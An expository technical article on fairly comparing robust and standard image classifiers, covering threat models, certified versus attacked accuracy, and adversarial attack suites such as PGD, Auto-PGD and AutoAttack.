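# Comparing robust and standard machine learning fairly: attacks, certificates and tuning

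## What a comparison of robust and standard learners measures

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers have studied it mostly on image classifiers, programs that assign a picture one label from a fixed list. Ordinary training produces classifiers that do very well on unaltered pictures and very badly on pictures that an opponent has edited slightly. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have proposed many training methods to close that gap. In *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) put this literature at more than 3,000 papers and wrote that it was often unclear which defences improve robustness and which only defeat the usual attacks.

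The best-known case is a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave it to GoogLeNet, an image classifier, which labelled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then raised or lowered every colour value in the picture by 0.007, choosing the direction they calculated would increase the network's error. This change is about the smallest an 8-bit image file can record, and too small for a person to see. GoogLeNet labelled the new picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example.

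Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect as many small changes adding up. Suppose a unit in the network sums n inputs, each multiplied by a weight of average size m. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by εmn, and in a photograph n is many thousands. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, so it is a poor substitute for an attack. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network with no defence misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples. Training on randomly noised digits reduced that only to 86.2%, while training on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9%.

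### Two training objectives

Write θ for a model's adjustable parameters, x for an input, y for its correct label, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The standard learner minimises the average loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,L(\theta,x,y)\,\big]$$

In practice, the average is over the training examples, and the procedure is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The formula does not include inputs near x.

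Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the robust learner's objective in a form that later work has largely kept:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

Here δ is a change to the input and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner maximum is the loss under the most damaging change to each input, and training minimizes that loss over the model's parameters. If S contains only δ = 0, the formula becomes the standard one.

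The robust objective takes the worst case over changes to each input but still averages over inputs, so a model can score well on it while some inputs remain very easy to attack. Jung and Szyller (2026) criticize the usual measures for this in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, arguing that a robust accuracy of 90% does not show which samples fail most easily or how small a change makes them fail.

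For networks of useful size, computing the inner maximum exactly at every training step is infeasible, so robust training approximates it. Adversarial training runs an attack on each input and uses the loss at the altered input it finds, which cannot exceed the true maximum. Certified training usually computes a number that the true maximum cannot exceed. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, therefore describe adversarial training as minimising a lower bound on the worst-case loss and certified training as minimising an upper bound. Studies later evaluate both families with attacks and certificates, so each family has been trained towards one of the two measures applied to it.

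The MNIST networks of Mądry and colleagues show how different the results of the two objectives can be. Their standard network correctly classified 99.2% of clean digits, but only 6.4% after a one-step attack. Their adversarially trained network correctly classified 98.8% of clean digits, and 89.3% under the hardest attack they ran.

### Threat models and budgets

The set S is part of a threat model, the statement of what a defence is supposed to withstand. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide a threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute.

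The goals of attackers and defenders depend on the application. An attacker may want any wrong label or one particular label. The makers of a malware detector may care only about malicious programs that it labels harmless.

For images, the usual way to limit an attacker's capability is a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the threat model permits, measured in a stated norm. A norm is a rule for turning a list of changes into a single size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any one value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Croce and colleagues use ε = 8/255 for ℓ∞ and ε = 0.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Image files store each pixel's red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so 8/255 means that the attacker may raise or lower each value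 by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range.

The two budgets permit different attacks. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colours, hence 3,072 values. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can change a single value by half its range, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids, but can change all the values equally by only about 2.3 levels each. Changing every value by 8 levels, which the ℓ∞ budget allows, gives an ℓ2 change of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Neither set of allowed changes contains the other, and a result under one norm does not transfer to the other.

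A budget also has to be small enough that the correct label doesn't change. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.7, with pixel values from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, so no classifier could have reached that accuracy against a competent attacker. Even sensible budgets cover only a narrow kind of attack. Carlini and colleagues concede that robustness to small ℓp changes (the family that includes ℓ2 and ℓ∞) does not imply robustness to realistic ones, but they defend the test because a model that fails it will almost certainly fail the broader one.

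The remaining part is the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture, parameters and defence, and can compute gradients, the directions in which small changes to the input raise the loss. A black-box attacker has none of this and may only be able to send queries and read the answers. Black-box attackers often build adversarial examples on a substitute network and hope that they also fool the target. Measured accuracy can depend heavily on which attacker is assumed. Mądry and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network with seven steps of projected gradient descent, an attack that raises the loss in small steps while staying within the budget. The network kept 50.0% accuracy when they attacked it directly, 64.2% when they built the examples on an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when they built them on a copy with standard training. Carlini and colleagues recommend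 the white-box assumption as the default, following the old rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works.

### Three accuracies and their order

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. True robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under every change the threat model allows. Ideally, a comparison would use true robust accuracy, but evaluators substitute two quantities they can measure. Attacked accuracy is the share of test inputs still classified correctly after the attacks the evaluators tried. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier, a program that searches for proofs, has proved that the model's answer stays correct under every allowed change.

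Measuring clean accuracy takes one run of the model per image. Measuring true robust accuracy requires showing, for each image, whether any allowed change causes an error. Sampling isn't enough, because the changes that cause errors may be a tiny fraction of those allowed. A single CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and if each can change by up to 8/255, it has 17 possible settings, which gives about 10^3780 variants of the image. Some methods are more efficient than checking every variant, but theorems limit how well they can do in general.

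Most of these theorems concern networks made of ReLUs, units that pass on a positive input and output zero otherwise. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows where the difficulty comes from by turning a logical formula into a network with one hidden layer. The formula has m clauses, each satisfied when at least one of three conditions holds. The network's largest possible output is exactly (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment of true and false leaves unsatisfied, so the output can reach m/3 only if some assignment satisfies the whole formula. A program that quickly found the worst-case output of every such network would therefore also quickly solve satisfiability, an NP-complete problem for which computer scientists know no fast general algorithm. Finding the worst-case output remains hard when small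 random noise is added to the network's weights.

The smallest successful change is also hard to approximate. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an estimate of it to within a factor of about ln n. Here n is the number of neurons in the network, and the size of a change is the sum of its absolute values.

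These results concern the worst networks an adversary could design, and Soltanalian says that they do not make typical trained networks hard to verify. Tjeng and colleagues computed the exact robust accuracy of a small MNIST classifier with 4,804 ReLUs at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. They found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test digits and proved that none existed for the rest, in roughly ten hours on eight processors. Larger networks remain hard to verify. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, call verification an open problem, and the competition's organisers generally do not know the correct answers to the test instances in advance.

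The ordering of the measures follows from their definitions. For test image i, let vᵢ = 1 if the verifier has a proof, rᵢ = 1 if the model is in fact correct under every allowed change, and aᵢ = 1 if the model is still correct after every attack tried; otherwise each is 0. A valid proof guarantees the fact, so vᵢ ≤ rᵢ. If the fact holds, no attack within the budget can succeed, so rᵢ ≤ aᵢ. Averaging over the N test images gives

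$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i v_i\ \le\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_i r_i\ \le\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_i a_i$$

or, in words, certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy. Clean accuracy sits above all three, because leaving the image alone is one of the allowed changes.

The chain holds only if all the figures refer to the same model, images and threat model, and if the proofs and counterexamples are valid. Computer arithmetic complicates the last condition. Earlier editions of the verification competition accepted counterexamples that violated the specification only when a small tolerance was allowed. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could then prove a property while another "refuted" it, and the judges could in principle have to mark both correct. The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on the input, and a counterexample that depends on tolerance in the output can no longer overturn a proof.

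A new adversarial example also affects the two bounds differently. Jung and Szyller note that a single one inside a certified region refutes the certificate. An attacked accuracy of 60% already reflects failures, so one more successful attack lowers the figure slightly but does not refute it.

### Two learners and 100 images

Suppose an evaluator tests two robust learners on the same 100 images under the same threat model. The numbers are invented.

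| | Certified | True robust accuracy | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner A | 45 | between 45 and 60 | 60 |
| Learner B | 52 | between 52 and 55 | 55 |

A leads by five images in attacked accuracy, while B leads by seven in certified accuracy. Both measurements are correct, but they do not determine the true order. A could be ahead by as many as eight images (60 against 52) or behind by as many as ten (45 against 55).

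The uncertainty about A comes from 15 images that the attacks failed to break and the verifier failed to certify. A may be robust on these images, with proofs too hard to find, or vulnerable to an attack that nobody ran. Taking the midpoint of the range would be a guess, since there is no evidence that the true value lies there. A stronger attack or a better verifier could settle which learner is ahead. If an attack broke nine of the 15, A would be robust on at most 51 images, fewer than the 52 already proved for B. If a verifier certified eleven of them, A would be robust on at least 56, more than the maximum possible for B. One learner is provably ahead on the test images only when its certified accuracy exceeds the other's attacked accuracy.

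Tests of real networks can also fail to show which one is more robust. Tjeng and colleagues tested two MNIST classifiers of identical architecture at a budget of 0.1. The one with certified training had a robust accuracy of exactly 95.62%, but they could establish only that the adversarially trained one had a robust accuracy between 92.79% and 95.79%.

### What to hold equal, and for which question

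The learners in the example at least faced the same test. A fair comparison has to hold five things equal:

- Threat model: the same norm, budget and attacker knowledge for every learner.
- Attack effort: equally determined attempts to break each one, including attacks designed for its particular defence.
- Tuning effort: the same number of trial settings for each method.
- Data: the same training examples, with any extra or synthetic ones counted.
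- Compute: the same model size and training budget, and the same time limit for proofs.

One network can appear more robust than another just because it faced a weaker attack. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues scored 95.6% against a one-step attack, 93.2% against a 40-step attack, and 89.3% against a 100-step attack restarted from 20 different points. Testing this network with the one-step attack and its rival with the restarted 100-step attack would give it an unearned advantage of about six points.

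How strictly the list applies depends on what the study is for. Someone choosing a model to deploy is comparing finished products, so it hardly matters that one developer had more data or a larger computing budget. They need to know whether the threat model resembles the attackers they expect and how serious a failure would be. Buyers in the invented example can choose without knowing the models' true order. One who needs guarantees has good reason to take B, which has 52 images proved safe, while one who believes that real attackers will be no stronger than the tested ones could reasonably take A.

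A researcher who wants to know whether a training idea works needs the whole list, because any inequality could also explain the result. In the CIFAR-10 table that Croce and colleagues printed, for example, one paper on data augmentation held first and third place, with 66.56% and 64.58% accuracy under attack, and a competing paper came second with 65.87%. The top two entries used the same architecture and extra data, while the third used a different network and added synthetic images but no outside data. Whether the augmentation paper beats its competitor therefore depends on which of its entries one compares. For certified training, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, object to comparing single entries at all, because each method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy and a single entry shows only one point on that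 curve.

How much accuracy robust training loses on clean, unaltered images is a separate question, and answering it requires a standard learner as the baseline. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues reported 95.2% clean accuracy for a wide network with standard training. Adversarial training of the same architecture gave 87.3% clean accuracy, a loss of about eight points, and 45.8% accuracy under their 20-step attack. Some loss may be unavoidable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, includes an informal theorem that for certain data distributions every robust classifier must have lower clean accuracy, because it has to ignore many weak clues that are useful on average but easy for an attacker to flip. The theorem establishes that such distributions exist, but not that photographs follow one.

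Experiments have not found that robust training lowers clean accuracy by a fixed amount either. In the MNIST experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, training on a mixture of clean and adversarial digits cut the error on clean digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, or ten fewer errors in a test set of 10,000. The effect also depends on network size. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against a strong attack, the networks assigned every image to the same class, although networks of the same size were accurate after standard training.

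## Attack suites: how they work and which attacks to include

Attacked accuracy is only as reliable as the attacks used to measure it. Evaluators therefore run an attack suite, a fixed set of attacks that tend to fail on different models, and score a model by the share of images it still classifies correctly under every attack. The most common suite for image classifiers is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020). Two are improved versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that Mądry and colleagues used for both training and testing.

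### Projected gradient descent

Despite its name, PGD climbs towards a higher loss. Under an ℓ∞ budget ε, one run goes like this.

1. Shift every colour value by a random amount of at most ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the altered image.
3. Move every value by a fixed step η, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
4. Project the result back into the allowed set. A value that has moved more than ε from the original returns to the edge of its range, and a value outside the limits of an image file returns to the nearest limit.
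5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

In symbols, with P for the projection and x⁽ᵏ⁾ for the image after k steps,

$$x^{(k+1)} = P\big(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^{(k)})\big)$$

If a colour value is 100 on the 0–255 scale and the budget is 8 levels, the allowed range is 92 to 108. If the random start puts the value at 105, the step is 2 and the gradient stays positive, the value moves to 107 and then to 109, which the projection cuts to 108. It stays there until the gradient changes sign. Under an ℓ2 budget, each step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole change if its length exceeds the budget.

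Evaluators usually repeat the attack from several random starting points, because a single run can stop at a low local maximum of the loss. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) uses typical settings: 20 steps of ε/4 from each of three starting points. It counts an image as successfully attacked if any run causes an error.

PGD's first weakness is its fixed step size. Large steps jump back and forth over a peak in the loss, while small ones may never get far from the starting point. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations on four robust networks, using seven step sizes between 2ε and ε/100. The loss levelled off after a few iterations except when the steps were extremely small, and those runs reached no higher a loss. A 1,000-step attack may therefore be hardly stronger than a 50-step one. The best step size also varied from model to model, so using one setting for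 every model tests some of them harder than others.

### A step size that adjusts itself

Auto-PGD, the replacement that Croce and Hein proposed, begins with a step of 2ε, enough to cross the whole allowed range in one move. At fixed checkpoints it decides whether to halve the step. In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints come at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the attack explores for a long time at first and refines more often towards the end. It halves the step if either of two conditions holds:

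- fewer than 75% of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the step stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss found so far has not improved since.

After each halving, the run restarts from the image with the highest loss so far, since a finer search makes most sense near the best candidate. Each move also carries some momentum. If z is where an ordinary PGD step would land, Auto-PGD moves to

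$$x^{(k+1)} = P\big(x^{(k)} + 0.75\,(z - x^{(k)}) + 0.25\,(x^{(k)} - x^{(k-1)})\big)$$

The user chooses only the number of iterations.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with the best of six ordinary versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. With the usual cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD left lower accuracy on 32 of the 43. The average gain was small, with Auto-PGD leaving an average accuracy of 54.00% and the ordinary version that was most often the best leaving 54.84%. On most of the models where Auto-PGD did worse, the extreme fixed step of 2ε worked best. The gradients of these models were of little use for finding adversarial examples, and PGD with such large steps behaves more like a random search.

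### Why the loss function matters more

A classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, and answers with the class that has the highest one. Write z_j for the logit of class j and p_j for the probability that the model computes from the logits. The cross-entropy loss and its gradient are

$$\mathrm{CE} = -z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j},\qquad \nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

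When the model is nearly certain of the correct class y, p_y is close to 1 and every other p_i is close to 0, so every term of the gradient is close to zero. Under ℓ∞, PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so its small size would not matter in exact arithmetic. In floating-point arithmetic, however, the gradient can round to zero, and since the sign of zero is zero, PGD then leaves the input unchanged.

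Suppose a model gives three classes logits of 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. The model gives that class a probability of about 87%. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change the model's answer on any image, so its true robustness is unchanged. But the runner-up's probability falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is far too small for single-precision arithmetic to represent, and the gradient becomes exactly zero. Researchers call this a form of gradient masking, and a defence can cause it by accident.

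Croce and Hein divided the logits of a published CIFAR-10 model by 10, 100 and 1,000 before running PGD. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack hardly worked. Rescaling alone gave a much more accurate estimate of the model's robust accuracy.

An older alternative, the margin loss of Carlini and Wagner, is simply the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. It is positive exactly when the model is wrong, and it doesn't fade as the model becomes confident. It still grows and shrinks with the logits, though, so an extreme rescaling could in principle disable it too. The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss removes that dependence by dividing by another gap between logits:

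$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y}{h_1 - h_3}$$

Here h₁ and h₃ are the highest and third-highest logits. In the example, the loss is (3 − 5)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives −200/400, which is also −0.5. Any positive factor cancels between the numerator and denominator, and any constant added to all the logits cancels within each difference. Rescaling therefore changes neither the loss nor its gradient for any image, so the attack follows the same path.

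AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class t:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = \frac{z_t - z_y}{h_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(h_3 + h_4)}$$

Here h₄ is the fourth-highest logit. The denominator has to change because, when the correct class ranks first and the target third, the original would equal the numerator with its sign reversed, and the loss would be stuck at −1. The attack runs once for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which on CIFAR-10 are all the wrong classes. In 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs, usually in 1,000 classes), accuracy was lower after the targeted runs than after untargeted runs from five starting points, in one case by 12.48 points.

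Across the 43 models, average accuracy was 48.53% under Auto-PGD with the untargeted DLR loss and 54.00% with cross-entropy. Switching from cross-entropy to DLR lowered accuracy by more than five points, while changing the step rule lowered it by less than one.

### FAB and Square Attack

Both versions of Auto-PGD search for the highest loss within a fixed budget. FAB (fast adaptive boundary), from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), searches for the smallest change that causes any error. At each step, it treats the boundary between two classes as flat near the current image and moves toward a nearby point on it. The evaluator then checks whether the change is within ε. The original version needs the gradient of every class's logit at every step, which takes too much compute with 1,000 classes, so AutoAttack uses a version that considers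 only the boundary with one target class at a time.

FAB still needs gradients, though Croce and Hein found it effective on some models where PGD fails because of misleading gradients. Square Attack is a black-box attack that uses only the model's output scores. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues based it on random search in *Square Attack* (2019). Each round picks a random square patch of the image, changes it by the full budget, and keeps the change if the loss improves. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) describes the squares shrinking on a fixed schedule, so that early rounds make broad changes and later ones adjust details. AutoAttack allows Square Attack 5,000 queries per image.

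### Counting success per input

AutoAttack counts an image as lost if at least one of the four attacks finds an adversarial example. One counterexample is enough to show that the model is not robust on that image. With aᵢⱼ = 1 when image i survives attack j, the suite's accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \min_j a_{ij}\ \le\ \min_j \frac{1}{N}\sum_i a_{ij}$$

The right-hand side is the accuracy under the best single attack. The two sides differ when attacks break different images. If two attacks each break 40 of 100 images but have only 30 in common, accuracy is 60% under either attack alone and 50% under both together.

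Averaging the attacks' results would be a mistake because adding a weak attack would raise the model's score. Under per-input counting, a useless attack takes computing time but doesn't change the score.

Results for five models from the 2020 re-test show why AutoAttack needs all four attacks. The figures are percentages of test images still classified correctly. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.3 for the MNIST model and 8/255 for the CIFAR-10 models, except the k-winners-take-all model, which was tested at 0.031.

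| Model | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Bilateral adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 | 66.9 |
| Substitute for cross-entropy in training, CIFAR-10 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
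| k-winners-take-all units, CIFAR-10 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Adversarial training, MNIST | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 | 89.62 |

For bilateral adversarial training, the whole suite broke 217 more of the 10,000 test images than FAB, the best single attack. The two adversarial training rows are networks from Mądry and colleagues, and on each of them the gradient attacks give nearly the same result. The k-winners-take-all model has a discontinuous output, so its gradients give little information about the effect of a small change to the input. On that model, FAB broke none of the images, while Square Attack broke most of them.

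The third row is the most extreme. The model classified 93.52% of clean images correctly, and Auto-PGD with cross-entropy lowered that accuracy by only four percentage points. Targeted DLR lowered it to 0% and untargeted DLR to 0.49%, so the choice of loss explains nearly all of the difference and the choice of targets very little. An evaluator who ran only the cross-entropy attack would have reported this as by far the most robust CIFAR-10 model at the time.

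### The 2020 re-test

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 deterministic models from recent defence papers, 43 trained for ℓ∞ robustness and six for ℓ2. Accuracy under attack was lower than published for all but one model. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The exception was 0.03 points above its published figure, which its developers had obtained with 180 restarts of a 200-step PGD attack, a test that needs far more computation than AutoAttack.

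The re-test also changed the models' ranking, mainly because some teams had attacked their own models more strongly than others had. Among the CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, the two with the highest published accuracies, 68.7% and 66.9%, fell to 36.45% and 26.93% under AutoAttack. Both scored below the much older network from Mądry and colleagues, which reached 44.04%. The model that ranked first under AutoAttack, at 59.53%, had a published accuracy of 62.5%.

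These results cover models from 2020 and earlier, and developers of later defences could test against AutoAttack from the start. It is still in common use. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes it as a popular benchmark and uses the same four attacks. Croce and Hein recommended it as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack. Their follow-up on the k-winners-take-all model supports that caution. Square Attack alone, with 10,000 queries and ten restarts, left 8.0% accuracy on 500 images, whereas the full suite had left 18.50% on the whole test set.

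### Comparing the attacks themselves

Developers of new attacks have the same incentives as developers of defences, and usually show that their own attack beats the older ones. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks under the same rules, on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet models. The code came from six public libraries and from the attacks' original developers.

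Each attack could use up to 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both forward passes (computing the prediction) and backward passes (computing gradients). Limiting iterations instead would have been unfair, since one iteration may need one pass or several. To enforce the limit without changing the attacks' code, the benchmark wrapped the model in a counter. Once an attack had used its 2,000 passes, the wrapped model returned correct predictions and zero gradients, so the attack could make no more progress. The benchmark also saved the best adversarial example from each run, because many implementations return the last image they reached even when an earlier one was better.

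To score an attack, Cinà and colleagues plot the model's accuracy against ε. A stronger attack pulls the curve down sooner and leaves a smaller area A beneath it. For comparison, they build an ideal attack by taking, for each image, the smallest successful change that any of the tested attacks found. With ρ₀ for clean accuracy and ε₀ for the budget at which the ideal attack leaves no correct answers, the optimality of an attack is

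$$\xi = \frac{\rho_0\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{attack}}}{\rho_0\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{ideal}}}$$

Suppose clean accuracy is 0.9 and ε₀ is 10 units, so their product is 9. If the ideal attack leaves an area of 3 and the attack under test leaves 4.5, its optimality is (9 − 4.5)/(9 − 3), or 75%. An attack that never succeeds scores zero. The ideal is only the best result among the attacks tested, so a score near 100% does not show that an attack finds the true smallest changes.

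No attack averaged 100% across the models, which supports combining attacks. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, targeted Auto-PGD scored highest at 97.6%, and the untargeted version scored 97.5%. None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size.

The same attack could score very differently in different implementations. Under ℓ1, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in its original code and about 26% in a library called ART. ART's version defaulted to five random starts instead of one, and it reached the benchmark's computing limit before it had tried smaller perturbation budgets. The low score is partly a result of that limit, since extra starts are useful when more computing time is available. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, the original code scored 39.1% using the cross-entropy loss, and another library's version scored 97% using the DLR loss.

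Cinà and colleagues report five programming errors and describe three, all of which make an attack crash on certain inputs. An attack that finishes but returns a poor result is more dangerous than one that crashes, because it is harder to notice and makes the model look more robust than it is. Running the attack with no limit on the size of the change catches some of these cases, since a working attack could then replace the whole image and should succeed every time. The boundary attack in the Foolbox library succeeded on only 38% to 43% of CIFAR-10 images, depending on the norm.

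### One budget or a whole curve

Most comparisons report accuracy at a single ε, such as 8/255, but one model can lead at small budgets and another at large ones. Attacks that look for the smallest successful change make it easy to plot accuracy against ε. They return a distance for each image, and accuracy at any ε is the share of images whose distance exceeds it.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, drew these curves for 20 CIFAR-10 and ten ImageNet models, using 1,000 images for each. The ranking of two of the CIFAR-10 models depended on the budget. At the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a model trained for ℓ∞ robustness kept 71.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, while one trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together kept 58.9%. At larger budgets, the second model was more accurate. It also scored slightly higher, 60.4 against 59.5, on an index that compares the area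 under each model's curve with the best obtainable from the whole pool.

When Scionis and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 models by AutoAttack at ten ℓ2 budgets, 17 of the 20 moved at least five places. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, all ten moved at least two. Some of this movement is unavoidable, because the ranking near a budget of zero reflects clean accuracy, while at a very large budget nearly every model fails and tiny differences decide the order. Under ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of models whose accuracy curves crossed beyond the standard budget.

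The area index avoids choosing a single ε, but it gives equal weight to every budget up to a large maximum, including budgets that few attackers would need and some at which the image may become ambiguous. A reader who knows which budgets matter for an application learns more from the curve than from the index.

Smallest-change attacks can also form a suite. Scionis and colleagues started with a pool of attacks that included a version of Auto-PGD that shrinks its budget after each success and widens it after each failure. An algorithm then built suites of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image, adding at each stage the attack that gained the most optimality per extra pass. They chose the suites on 17 models and tested them on the other 13. Over the whole curve, the largest suite matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models under ℓ1, 12 under ℓ2 and ten under ℓ∞. At AutoAttack's standard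 ℓ∞ budget, however, it matched or beat AutoAttack on only five of the 13, and the models' accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.2 points lower on average. The pool has no gradient-free attack, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot faithfully test defences that hide their gradients.

The nested suites are meant to save time. More passes can only lower a model's curve, so Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new defence as soon as its curve under the small suite lies below an established defence's curve under the large one. The new defence would also do worse under the large suite, but this doesn't prove that the established defence is more robust, because its curve is only an upper bound on its robustness and a better attack might lower it.

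### How many steps are enough

In this literature, "budget" can also mean the amount of computation an attack may use. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept ε fixed and increased the number of PGD steps from 10 to 200. They tested 42 pretrained image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of features, each with a simple classifier on top. The encoder ViT-B/16 kept 60.1% of its correct answers under the 10-step attack and 8.4% under the 200-step attack. DINO ViT-S/16 lost only 2.0 percentage points, but 17 of the 42 encoders lost at least 20.

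Accuracy under the short attack gave no hint of which encoders would collapse. The rank correlation between the two was −0.006. A better predictor was a quantity that Huang and colleagues call drift. The margin is the correct class's logit minus that of its closest competitor on the clean image. Let D₁ be the fall in the margin after one step of full size, D₁₀ the fall after the 10-step attack, and L the fall that the gradient at the clean image predicts. Then

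$$\text{drift} = \frac{D_{10} - D_{1}}{L}$$

If the gradient predicts a fall of 2, one step achieves 1.8 and ten steps achieve 3, the drift is (3 − 1.8) / 2 = 0.6. High drift means that the attack gained a lot by changing direction along the way, so a longer attack is likely to gain more. An encoder's median drift had a rank correlation of 0.811 with its later collapse. If an evaluator could run the long attack on only 11 encoders, choosing those with the highest drift would find 11 of the 17 fragile ones, compared with five if they chose by accuracy under the short attack. The 10-step attacks took 2.15 GPU-hours for the whole pool, while the 200-step attacks took 41.03.

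The loss alone is a poorer guide. In a small study of clothing images, Durgule found that the average loss rose similarly during attacks on adversarially trained models with very different robust accuracies. The number of steps before the first error distinguished the models better.

### Shortened suites

Full suites take a lot of computation, so researchers with little hardware cut them down. Wang (2026) did this in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, which proposes a new final layer for existing robust classifiers that labels an image by its distance from typical examples of each class. To test the layer on a single graphics card, Wang left out FAB, cut the gradient attacks from 100 steps to 40, and used a quarter of the CIFAR test images. Wang estimates that the resulting accuracies are about 0.5 points higher than on the public RobustBench ranking.

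The reported gains on CIFAR range from 0.4 to 5.6 points. The smallest, which took one CIFAR-100 model from 42.7% to 43.1%, is less than an offset of half a point. If a reader compared the new figure with the old model's score on the public ranking, and the full offset applied, the apparent gain would more than double. A gain of 0.4 points on 2,500 images is also only ten images, so sampling error could account for it.

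Wang argues that the comparison is still fair because both versions of each model faced the same shortened test. That holds if shortening the test raises both versions' scores equally, but there are reasons to doubt that it does. Huang and colleagues' results show that models can differ widely in how much a longer attack lowers their scores, although their encoders are a different kind of model from Wang's adversarially trained classifiers. Wang also says that an abrupt switch in the new layer makes gradients unreliable, and the test includes extra attacks on substitute models for that reason. Extra attack steps could therefore lower the new version's score more than the old version's.

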